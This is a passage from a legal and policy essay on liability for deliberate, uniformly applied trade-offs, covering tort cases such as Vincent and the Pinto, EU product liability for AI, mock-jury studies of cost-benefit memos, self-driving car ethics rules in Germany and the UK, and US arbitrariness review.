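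In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that a ship's crew had done what prudent seamanship required in a storm, and said they did not have to try every possible experiment. It still made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by holding it against the dock. The court compared them to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

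Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis argued that a crew who had taken due care were not at fault, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of storms. The majority had said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had parted without negligence and the ship had struck another dock. Lewis saw no sense in making liability depend on whether the crew had replaced the ropes.

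If the majority was right to emphasise deliberate choice, automation strengthens the argument for compensation. An autopilot instructed to hold a ship against a dock would carry out a trade-off that somebody had chosen in advance. But *Vincent* would not help B's family much, because the shipowner used the plaintiffs' dock to save its own property, whereas the ambulance service took nothing that belonged to B. *Vincent* is more useful as a reply to an operator who argues that nobody owes anything for harm caused by a justified decision.

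### Strict liability in the European Union

Under *strict liability*, a defendant has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products "regardless of fault", as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The directive covers AI and other software, and Inside Privacy lists psychological harm among the losses people can claim for.

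To hold a manufacturer strictly liable for an injury, the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Dispatch software that correctly sends the only ambulance to A is not defective merely because B died. But if the software sent the ambulance to the wrong person because it misinterpreted accented speech, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that it had tested the software carefully or that every copy made the same mistake.

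It can be difficult to prove that a learned model is defective without access to it. The directive therefore gives claimants better access to evidence, and courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*).

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft legislation. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's older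 rules for a time.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Fault still matters in negligence, and so does *foreseeability*. A person is not negligent for failing to prevent a harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated. The makers and users of learned models may therefore have a defence, because nobody wrote out the rule that caused the harm. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that when an AI agent works through a long task, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

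Selbst thinks the difficulty of foreseeing harm is often misdescribed. He recalls that AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made one move so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but the program was still playing Go. Similarly, if diagnostic software fails, the victim will be a patient and the injury will be the kind a wrong diagnosis causes. Both are foreseeable under ordinary doctrine.

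The software is valuable because it finds patterns that a doctor can't, so she often cannot foresee which of its recommendations will be wrong. A court could hold her liable for every error, which would amount to strict liability, or only for the obvious ones. Selbst expects courts to prefer the second course and to treat the other errors as unforeseeable in practice. Total injuries might fall, but the people who were still injured would regularly go without compensation.

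Negligence law usually adapts to a new technology as people learn how it fails. Selbst doubts that this will happen with AI unless legislators require systems to be transparent and interpretable. Companies keep their failures secret, and learned models may be trained on local data and updated after sale, so two copies of a product can make different mistakes. This inconsistency weakens an injured person's case, because they could cite earlier victims' injuries as evidence if every copy failed in the same way.

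Selbst was writing about single-purpose tools, while Abungu deals with agents that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules a hospital's operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says that nobody could have predicted how the agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data. In states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case to decide whether there was a duty, that argument could end the lawsuit before it reached a jury.

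Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. Developers use complex models because these perform better than simpler ones that people could understand, and they let a system work out its own strategies instead of specifying every step. Abungu calls these *abstraction choices* and concludes that, when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, courts should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. The developer could still argue later that it had taken reasonable care or that the harm was too remote.

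One objection is that nearly every AI company makes the same choices. Abungu answers, as Hand answered the tug owners, that a whole industry can fall short. A more serious difficulty is that the choices may have been good ones. Abungu accepts that the risks of opaque models are inseparable from their benefits. If so, avoiding the risks would mean giving up the benefits, which is a very heavy burden under Hand's formula, and a developer who declined to do so might not be in breach. The argument therefore gives more support to making developers pay for injuries, as in *Vincent*, than to finding them careless, as in *Carroll Towing*.

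Whether a harm counts as foreseeable will depend largely on how specifically courts describe it. "An agent that manages operating rooms injured a patient" is easy to foresee, while "the agent moved this patient down the list because of an oddity in Tuesday's data" is not. Abungu cites the scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who think it should be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, but courts must still decide which harms are unforeseeable.

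A developer that argues its system is consistent weakens its claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the scheduling agent always gives the same output for the same input, the developer could have run it on the hospital's past records and looked for patients it wrongly moved down the list. Testing cannot cover every input, so the first death might still have been unforeseeable. But once the developer learns of that death, it knows that the same facts will produce the same mistake.

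## How do jurors and judges react to a trade-off worked out in advance?

A company that compares the cost of a repair with the injuries it would prevent is doing what the Hand formula requires. It is also putting in writing that it expects some people to be hurt. If one of them sues, the analysis could be used as evidence that the company took care, or that it knew of the danger and went ahead.

### Punitive damages

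Most damages compensate the injured person, but *punitive damages* are an extra sum that punishes the defendant and deters others from doing the same. Carelessness is not enough to justify them. In a 1986 article archived online by the Cato Institute, the economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner explained that courts reserve them for deliberate and outrageous wrongdoing, conscious disregard of other people's interests, or recklessness.

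A defendant who consciously disregarded a risk of harm can owe punitive damages without having wanted to hurt anyone. An explicit decision rule can make that disregard easier to prove, because whoever wrote the rule had to think about the harm beforehand.

Jurors may not accept a sound analysis as a defense, though in principle it should still protect the company. Under Hand's formula, a company is not negligent if it leaves out a repair that would cost more than the harm it prevents, so leaving it out can hardly be reckless.

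### The Pinto memo

In 1972 a Ford Galaxy hit a stalled, nearly new Ford Pinto from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. According to Gaynell Gavin in Belt Magazine, the Pinto's driver died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his face and entire body. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the lower sum in 1981, holding that "malice" in California's law on punitive damages included conscious disregard of a probable injury.

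The case is famous because of a Ford cost-benefit memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed inexpensive improvements for eight years because an internal analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed they would not be profitable. In the memo, Ford considered a fuel-system change that would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all. It estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths by burning, which it valued at $200,000 each, and put the total benefit at $49.5 million.

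The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to a summary of his findings on the legal blog Overlawyered, the memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto. It dealt with cars that roll over, not cars hit from behind, and left out what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. Ford prepared it for federal regulators in 1973, the year after Grimshaw's car burned, to oppose a stricter rule on fuel systems. It used the regulators' own estimates of the value of a life.

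This correction does not clear Ford. A trade-off still counted against the company, though not the one in the famous memo. The appeals court found evidence that Ford knew of the danger from crash tests and put off cheap repairs to save money.

### A 50-cent part

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, called it the largest punitive award ever made in a personal injury case, and attributed it partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

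Viscusi, an economist, also discusses the death of six-year-old Sergio Jimenez in 1994. His mother ran a red light, and another car hit their Dodge minivan at less than 15 miles an hour. The van rolled over, the rear door opened, and the boy, who was not wearing a seat belt, fell out. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court later overturned the award.

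Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50-cent cost of fixing one van's latch with a child's life. A fair comparison would weigh the 50 cents against the small chance that the latch in any one van would lead to a death, or the cost of fixing every van against all the deaths prevented.

### Viscusi's experiment

To test whether jurors punish companies for analysing risks, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car accident. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, describes the design. In every version, a car maker knew that a defective electrical system was causing ten deaths by burning each year, and decided not to change it. Viscusi varied four things:

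- whether the company had compared costs and benefits before deciding;
- whether it valued a life at $800,000, based on what courts typically awarded in compensation, or used a federal regulator's higher value, which Feigenson gives as $4 million in one place and $3 million in another;
- whether it had made a mistake, calculating that the change would cost $4 million for each life saved when the true figure was $2 million;
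- whether the change would really have cost $1 million or $4 million for each life saved.

Each participant read one version. The effects on punitive awards were as follows (a geometric mean is an average that gives less weight to a few enormous awards):

| Difference between versions | Geometric mean award | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| The company had done an analysis | 1.5 times as high | 10 times as high |
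| The analysis used the higher value of life | 20% higher | nearly 3 times as high |
| The analysis contained the mistake | no increase | no increase |
| Saving a life would have cost less | no increase | no increase |

The increase from doing any analysis at all fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Viscusi's working paper reported that analyses also made punitive awards more frequent, but the published abstract stated only that sound analyses did not make such awards less likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an analysis fails to protect a company than that it harms the company.

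Participants punished a company more when it valued a life at $3 million than when it used $800,000, even though the higher value makes customers safer. A company that uses $800,000 will reject any repair that costs more than that for each life saved, while one that uses $3 million will make many of those repairs. Viscusi attributes this result to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. A juror who has read "$3 million" will tend to name a larger sum than one who has read "$800,000".

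Participants also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the company's decision. They did not punish the company more for getting its sums wrong or for refusing a cheaper way to save lives. But a follow-up by Viscusi (2002) in *Punitive Damages* found that, although mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, the size of their awards depended on how the analysis was presented.

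He also tested people's reactions to a trade-off that passed Hand's test. An airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. In one version there was a 1 in 10 chance of a $15,000 loss, and in another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $1.5 billion loss that included 290 deaths. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version, less than the cost of the repair, but 84% of participants awarded punitive damages. The share was 74% to 78% when only property was at risk and 95% to 96% when people died. About 90 judges considered the same cases, and around 30% awarded punitive damages, rising to 69% for the version with 290 deaths.

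### Mistakes or different values?

Viscusi took the car experiment as a sign of hindsight bias, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the results for the sake of argument but doubted this explanation. To detect hindsight bias, researchers must compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. All of Viscusi's participants knew that people had died, and he had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggested that the results might partly reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

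If jurors overestimate risks, better evidence or a different decision-maker might help. If they think it wrong to let people burn to save money, they haven't made a factual mistake, and the company needs a moral argument. In the cargo door case, for example, Feigenson points out that $2,000 is not much more than the expected loss of $1,500, and that jurors might reasonably expect an airline to spend somewhat more than the expected loss when lives are at stake. Some of the judges may have thought so too.

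Feigenson also suggests that participants who read about a car maker, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis may have thought of the Ford Pinto. If so, a largely mistaken story about one memo has made jurors more suspicious of all such memos. Even MacCoun repeats the story as fact in his reply.

The other explanation is that a written analysis makes it hard for a company to deny that it knew people would be hurt. People usually blame deliberate harm most and accidents least, but harm from a mass-produced product seems to be both. If one widget in a million injures someone, a company that sells enough of them knows that it will injure people, although it does not know whom. The same is true of an operator that applies one decision rule to millions of cases.

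### What mock trials leave out

Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the wider research programme that included Viscusi's experiments. Exxon paid for much of the research and cited the results in its appeal against a punitive award of about $5 billion for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar objected mainly to the methods. In one of the programme's other experiments, the whole trial consisted of thirteen sentences, only two of which gave the defendant's side. A real company would call experts to explain its analysis and would argue for a lower award. Viscusi's participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate.

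Real juries seldom award punitive damages against manufacturers. Feigenson cites a study of 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, and about 7% of those were for defective products.

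These figures show that Viscusi's percentages should not be applied to ordinary lawsuits. They do not refute him, because few real trials include a document in which the company weighed deaths against costs. MacCoun thinks simulations can reveal whether a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. By that standard, the car experiment gives companies a reason to worry about their records, but they can't use it to calculate how much those records will cost them.

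### The same accident, with and without a driver

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested whether people also judge a harm more severely when a machine causes it. They had 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American, read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after light reflected from a mirrored building made the road look clear. Half read that the light fooled a human driver, and the rest read that it fooled the sensors of a fully self-driving car. Both versions stated that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

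In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a person was driving. The difference could decide a case, because the pedestrian would get nothing if she was more than half to blame. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of the judges would have let her recover something, compared with 51% when a person was driving.

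Some judges read a version that named the driver. They assigned the driver 39% of the fault when the name was Brad, 43% when it was DeShawn and 47% when it was Bonnie. The self-driving taxi's share was not significantly different from Bonnie's, so stereotypes may count against some human drivers as well as machines.

In the second study, 436 judges considered the case of an injured pedestrian who had done nothing wrong. The taxi company had accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. Among those who gave a figure, the average was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person was driving. A few very large awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 for both. But 13% of judges awarded nothing when a person was driving, compared with 6% when the taxi drove itself, and an analysis that allowed for the uneven spread of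 awards still found a statistically significant difference.

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars. They concede that the first result has a more charitable explanation. A driver can cause an accident through a moment's inattention, while a self-driving car's mistake may come from engineers who failed to test it properly. Tort law makes a similar distinction when it excuses people who have to act in a sudden emergency. The second result is harder to defend, because the injury was identical and fault was no longer in dispute.

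Neither study involved a deliberate trade-off. Rachlinski and Wistrich also review experiments that did, in which a car swerves and kills one person to avoid killing five. In one, participants approved of the choice whether a person or a machine made it, but in related work by members of the same team, people held the machine more responsible for it. A third study found that people were more willing to call the choice moral when a human made it. But when a person and a computer share control of a car and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the person more.

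Injured people may also be more willing to sue over a machine's mistake. In a survey experiment on autonomous vehicles, people were significantly more likely to say they would sue when an algorithm had been driving than when a human had, although the same negligence standard applied to both. An operator could therefore face higher costs even if every judge and juror were impartial.

### Cases that reach a jury

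Jurors had little chance to react in early lawsuits over self-driving cars. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, by Marchant and Bazzi, describes how an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled its automatic braking. The company quickly settled with her relatives. General Motors also settled with a motorcyclist who collided with one of its self-driving cars, although the police blamed only him. Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to be harsh, partly because these cars can avoid collisions that human drivers could not, so a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have done better.

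In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to him and one-third to Tesla. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that Tesla designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but deliberately let drivers use it on other roads. The jury awarded punitive damages even though that policy applied to every driver.

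If careful analysis leads to larger damages awards, companies have a reason to avoid it. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that General Motors neglected systematic safety analysis partly because courts were hostile to it. The company failed to report a faulty ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths. Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that do such analysis.

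A company that uses a learned model may never write down what a life is worth, but it could still face the same evidence in court as a company that did. If the model's outputs are repeatable, an expert witness with access to it can run it on thousands of invented cases and estimate how it trades one person's risk against another's.

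## May a machine be told in advance whom to put at risk?

Courts usually judge a harmful trade-off after someone has been hurt. With self-driving cars, governments have begun to set rules in advance for how a machine may distribute risk. Those rules show whether lawmakers think a consistent, well-meant decision rule is enough to justify harm.

Much of the debate began with the *trolley problem*. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man is working on the other. If software is driving the tram, somebody may have to decide long before the accident which men it will hit.

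### From the trolley to the passing distance

In 2012 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith used a version of this problem to argue that vehicle design doesn't always have one right answer, and that engineers shouldn't presume to know the right answer. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Smith (2015) wanted to curb the example's influence. He suggested that in an emergency a car could weigh a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in its lane. Such a car would sometimes get things wrong, but he thought this was worth accepting if automation's larger benefits arrived sooner.

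In a 2017 law review article on cost-benefit analysis in automated driving, Smith paired the trolley problem with the Ford Pinto. The Pinto is the closer comparison for most of what a self-driving car does. Ford never chose a victim, but the Pinto's design put everyone who rode in it at a small risk. A self-driving car also spreads small risks over many people through its speed, its following distance and the room it gives cyclists.

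Suppose a car is overtaking cyclists on a two-lane road. A wider gap protects the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented figures for serious injuries in every 10 million overtakings:

| Driver and gap | Cyclists | People in cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, various gaps | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Software, 1 metre | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Software, 1.5 metres | 4 | 2 | 6 |
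| Software, 2 metres | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A company that counts every injury equally will choose 1.5 metres. To see what the other settings imply, let *w* be the weight the company gives to a cyclist's injury, when an injury to someone in a car counts as 1. The weighted harm is then:

- 8*w* + 1 at 1 metre
- 4*w* + 2 at 1.5 metres
- 2*w* + 5 at 2 metres

The 1-metre gap is best only if *w* is below 1/4, and the 2-metre gap only if *w* is above 3/2. So if injuries are all that matter, a company whose cars leave 1 metre is acting as if a cyclist's injury mattered less than a quarter as much as a passenger's. This is true even if nobody writes that number down and the car never has to choose between two people. It is also true if the car leaves exactly 1 metre every time and its designers wish cyclists well.

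### What German law forbids

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to write ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules. Under these rules, designers should try to prevent dilemmas from arising. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must sacrifice property or animals before people, and it must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

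Applying such a distinction evenly would not make it acceptable. A car that always spares the younger of two people could be perfectly consistent, and its programmer might only want to save as many years of life as possible and regret the danger to older people. The commission would still prohibit it. Patients who want the British liver scheme to count more years of future life appeal to a similar reason, so a reason that people take seriously in one setting may be forbidden in another.

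The commission found it harder to decide whether numbers should count. It prohibited "offsetting" victims against each other, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. In a 2006 case about shooting down hijacked planes, Germany's constitutional court had ruled that innocent people may not be sacrificed to save other potential victims. The commission argued that programming a car is different because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. Before an accident, a program that reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure" is also in the interest of those who later become its victims. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

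This is the argument that people would have accepted the rule in advance. The overtaking example shows how hard its condition is to meet. Compared with human drivers, software that leaves 1.5 metres cuts injuries by 43% for cyclists and 67% for people in cars. At 2 metres, the cuts are 71% and 17%. Both settings make everyone safer, but cyclists and people in cars benefit by different amounts. A cyclist could agree that 1.5 metres is better than human driving and still ask why the software doesn't leave 2 metres.

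The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many will survive.

They also doubted that a program could replace a driver's judgement in a true dilemma. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides this afterwards, based on the circumstances of the case. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, an article on the German legislation, makes a similar point with an example from 1915. The jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and will kill someone whichever way he steers, and concluded that the law should certainly not punish him. But, as with the emergency doctrine in negligence, this leniency is for a driver who has no time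 to think, so it is a poor guide to rules written in advance.

Germany turned part of this into law in 2021. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
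- It gives human life the highest priority when different interests are at stake.
- It gives no further weight to personal characteristics when danger to one life or another is unavoidable.

The statute kept these conditions but left out the commission's ban on offsetting. It therefore neither forbids nor explicitly requires a car to save the larger number of people. A year later the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) issued the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree that included a rule against putting the safety of a car's occupants above that of people outside it. A Mercedes representative had earlier said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

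The ban on weighing personal characteristics was still in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service. But the ban has had little practical testing, because driverless vehicles may operate only in approved areas, EU-wide approval covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, and manufacturers have not yet introduced them in significant numbers.

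### Protecting groups of road users

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission made a non-binding recommendation that every category of road user, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, should be at least as safe around automated vehicles as around conventional ones. Each new model and each update would have to meet this standard, so a manufacturer could not use a good fleet average to hide a dangerous model. It also could not justify extra injuries by pointing to cleaner air or lighter traffic.

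This standard rules out the 1-metre gap because injuries to cyclists rise from 7 to 8, even though total injuries fall from 13 to 9. It allows both wider gaps. The group also asked developers to reduce disparities between categories of road user, which is a reason to reconsider the 1.5-metre gap. That gap makes cyclists safer than they are with human drivers, but raises their share of injuries from just over half to two-thirds.

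The group hoped that good rules for spreading risk would also settle the rare dilemmas. Because traffic rules are a means to safety, it thought a car might sometimes be allowed to break one if it could produce an explanation. The courts would then decide whether breaking the rule was justified.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, as CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* notes. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer with these vehicles than without them. In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, and invited comments until 9 September.

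A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The draft describes how a careful and competent driver behaves but sets no numerical target. The government explained that British deployments would for some time be too small to show whether vehicles had met one.

None of the ten principles mentions a choice between victims, but the sixth covers how risk is spread. It requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government's explanation is stricter and rules out any overall improvement that makes a group less safe. The 1-metre gap clearly fails the stricter test, but it might pass the sixth principle if ministers decided that a rise from 7 injuries to 8 was not disproportionate.

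Good driving doesn't guarantee a fair spread of risk. A car that overtakes smoothly and legally could impress an examiner even if giving cyclists slightly more room would prevent many injuries. The pattern of injuries might become clear only after thousands of cars had been on the road for years. The Act requires ministers to monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it every year, which gives them a chance to notice it.

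### The Moral Machine

Lawmakers could ask the public instead of experts. In the Moral Machine survey, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website saw a car that was about to crash and chose between two outcomes. The scenes varied in the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. More than two million people made about 40 million choices. Their strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

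The participants were volunteers, so they did not represent the world's population. They also knew exactly who would die in each scene, while a real car can only estimate the chances. But suppose better surveys found the same preferences in every country for the next fifty years. A rule that favoured the young would then be both popular and consistent, but German law would still forbid it. Protections against discrimination would be of little use if they lapsed whenever a majority consistently wanted to discriminate.

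*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas* nevertheless argues that lawmakers shouldn't ignore such surveys, partly because most people need to find the rules acceptable. It cites the strong preference for saving more lives as a reason to question Germany's reluctance to base such choices on the number of lives saved. It also argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not rule out programming cars to save the larger number of people.

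Yet the survey that found a preference for saving more people also found a preference for saving younger people. Anyone who wants to follow the first and reject the second needs a reason from outside the survey. Small changes to a scenario can also alter people's judgements. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson observed that most people would let a bystander divert a tram from five people towards one, but would not let anyone push a man off a bridge to stop the tram, even though both acts sacrifice one person to save five.

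### Are forced choices a distraction?

Many people who work on self-driving cars are tired of these puzzles. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) reports that they are among the questions the companies' chief executives hear most often. Roff (2018), in *The Folly of Trolleys*, argues that the focus on them hides design choices that matter far more morally. She starts by describing how the cars choose actions, using a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for acting when you can only estimate the state of the world. For each action, the system multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Somebody has to choose those values, and they affect ordinary journeys as well as crashes.

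Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, objects instead that the moral debate overlooks the legal incentives of profit-maximising companies. If he is right, solving the trolley problem is unlikely by itself to change what a company does. But a legal ban could, so his argument also gives lawmakers a reason to decide which trade-offs to allow.

Defenders of the forced-choice cases reply that even very unusual situations will occur when millions of cars are on the road. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas* adds that refusing to plan for them is itself a decision, because a plan might have saved lives. It also argues that lawmakers should make this decision, rather than manufacturers or car owners.

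Forced choices are also useful as tests. If a car passes too close to a cyclist, its designers may have underestimated the danger or given too little weight to the cyclist's safety, and it can be hard to tell which. In a simulation, a tester can force the car to hit one of two pedestrians who face equal danger and differ only in apparent age. If it hits the older one even after the tester swaps their positions, it is probably giving weight to age. Such tests are especially valuable for a learned model, because testers can't read the weight it gives to age from its code.

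Forcing the car to choose in a simulated dilemma is a good way to look for a forbidden preference, but a poor guide to how most people will be hurt. The dilemma may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the car's behaviour there may not show how it treats people on an ordinary road. Testers would learn more about cyclists' everyday risk by measuring thousands of overtakings.

### The same fact, used for different reasons

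Cars should still be able to take age into account. Britain's draft principles call for them to be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. German law forbids a car to rank lives by age, for example by steering towards an older person because a child has longer to live. But its ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics doesn't prevent a car from using age to predict what might happen, as when it gives a child extra room because children run into the road.

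The German ban covers personal characteristics such as age, but it doesn't clearly cover conduct. Streetsblog mentions a case discussed by Chris Gerdes, an automotive researcher at Stanford, in which a cyclist runs a red light in front of a self-driving car. The ban may not stop the car from giving less weight to the cyclist's safety for that reason. Whether the car should do so is a separate moral question, and programming every car to answer it the same way would not settle it.

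These laws and proposals therefore limit the reasons a decision rule may use, as well as how evenly an operator applies it. An older pedestrian hit by a car that always spares the young could not complain that it had made an exception for her, or that its programmer wanted to hurt her. According to the sufficiency claim, the harm would need no further justification, but under German law the car should never have been allowed on the road.

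## When do courts call a uniformly applied government rule arbitrary?

German law limits the reasons on which a self-driving car may act. American law more broadly requires federal agencies to have good reasons for most of what they do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law".

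In *arbitrariness review*, a court checks whether an agency reached its decision through coherent reasoning. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own judgement for the agency's. According to *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, they look for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency that says only that it applied the same rule to everyone has not shown that connection.

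### Seat belts and nuclear waste

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Two years earlier, the federal road safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in almost every car, and the regulator doubted that these would help, because drivers could detach most of them. The Supreme Court held that the decision was arbitrary because, even if the belts were useless, the regulator could have required airbags and had given no reason for not doing so.

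The Court said that a decision would normally be arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence; or
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to the agency's expertise.

An agency can fail this test even if it treats everyone alike. The regulator had released every carmaker from the same requirement, and the Court did not need to find that the regulator meant to harm motorists. A court that finds a decision arbitrary usually sends it back to the agency, which may reach the same result again if it has better reasons. The regulator therefore didn't have to choose airbags after losing the case.

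Less than three weeks earlier, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court had upheld another uniform rule. It required officials licensing any nuclear power plant to assume that certain waste would never escape once buried. The nuclear regulator had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why the assumption was reasonable. The Court said that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The nuclear rule and the seat belt decision were both uniform, but the nuclear regulator had given better reasons.

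### Consistency between cases and over time

Inconsistency can still make a decision arbitrary, because courts expect an agency to treat similar cases similarly or explain the difference. Suppose an agency lets one factory release warm water into a river but refuses its neighbour, saying that warm water kills fish. That is a good reason to refuse both factories, but it doesn't explain why the agency treated them differently. The second factory can therefore challenge the refusal, even though it would have been sensible if the first factory had never applied.

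The agency may be able to justify treating the two factories differently, for example if the river can absorb the heat from one but not from both. If the agency can't, a court will usually tell it to reconsider instead of ordering it to grant the permit. So the second factory is entitled to an explanation, but not necessarily to the same outcome.

An agency may also change its policy. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) abandoned its policy of tolerating isolated swear words on television. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this change was not arbitrary. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have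 relied heavily on the old one.

The broadcasters won a second case in 2012 because they had aired the programmes before the FCC changed its policy and had no fair warning of the change. But the 2009 ruling still lets an agency change how it weighs competing concerns, as the FCC could with offence and free expression, provided that it explains why.

### The humanities grants

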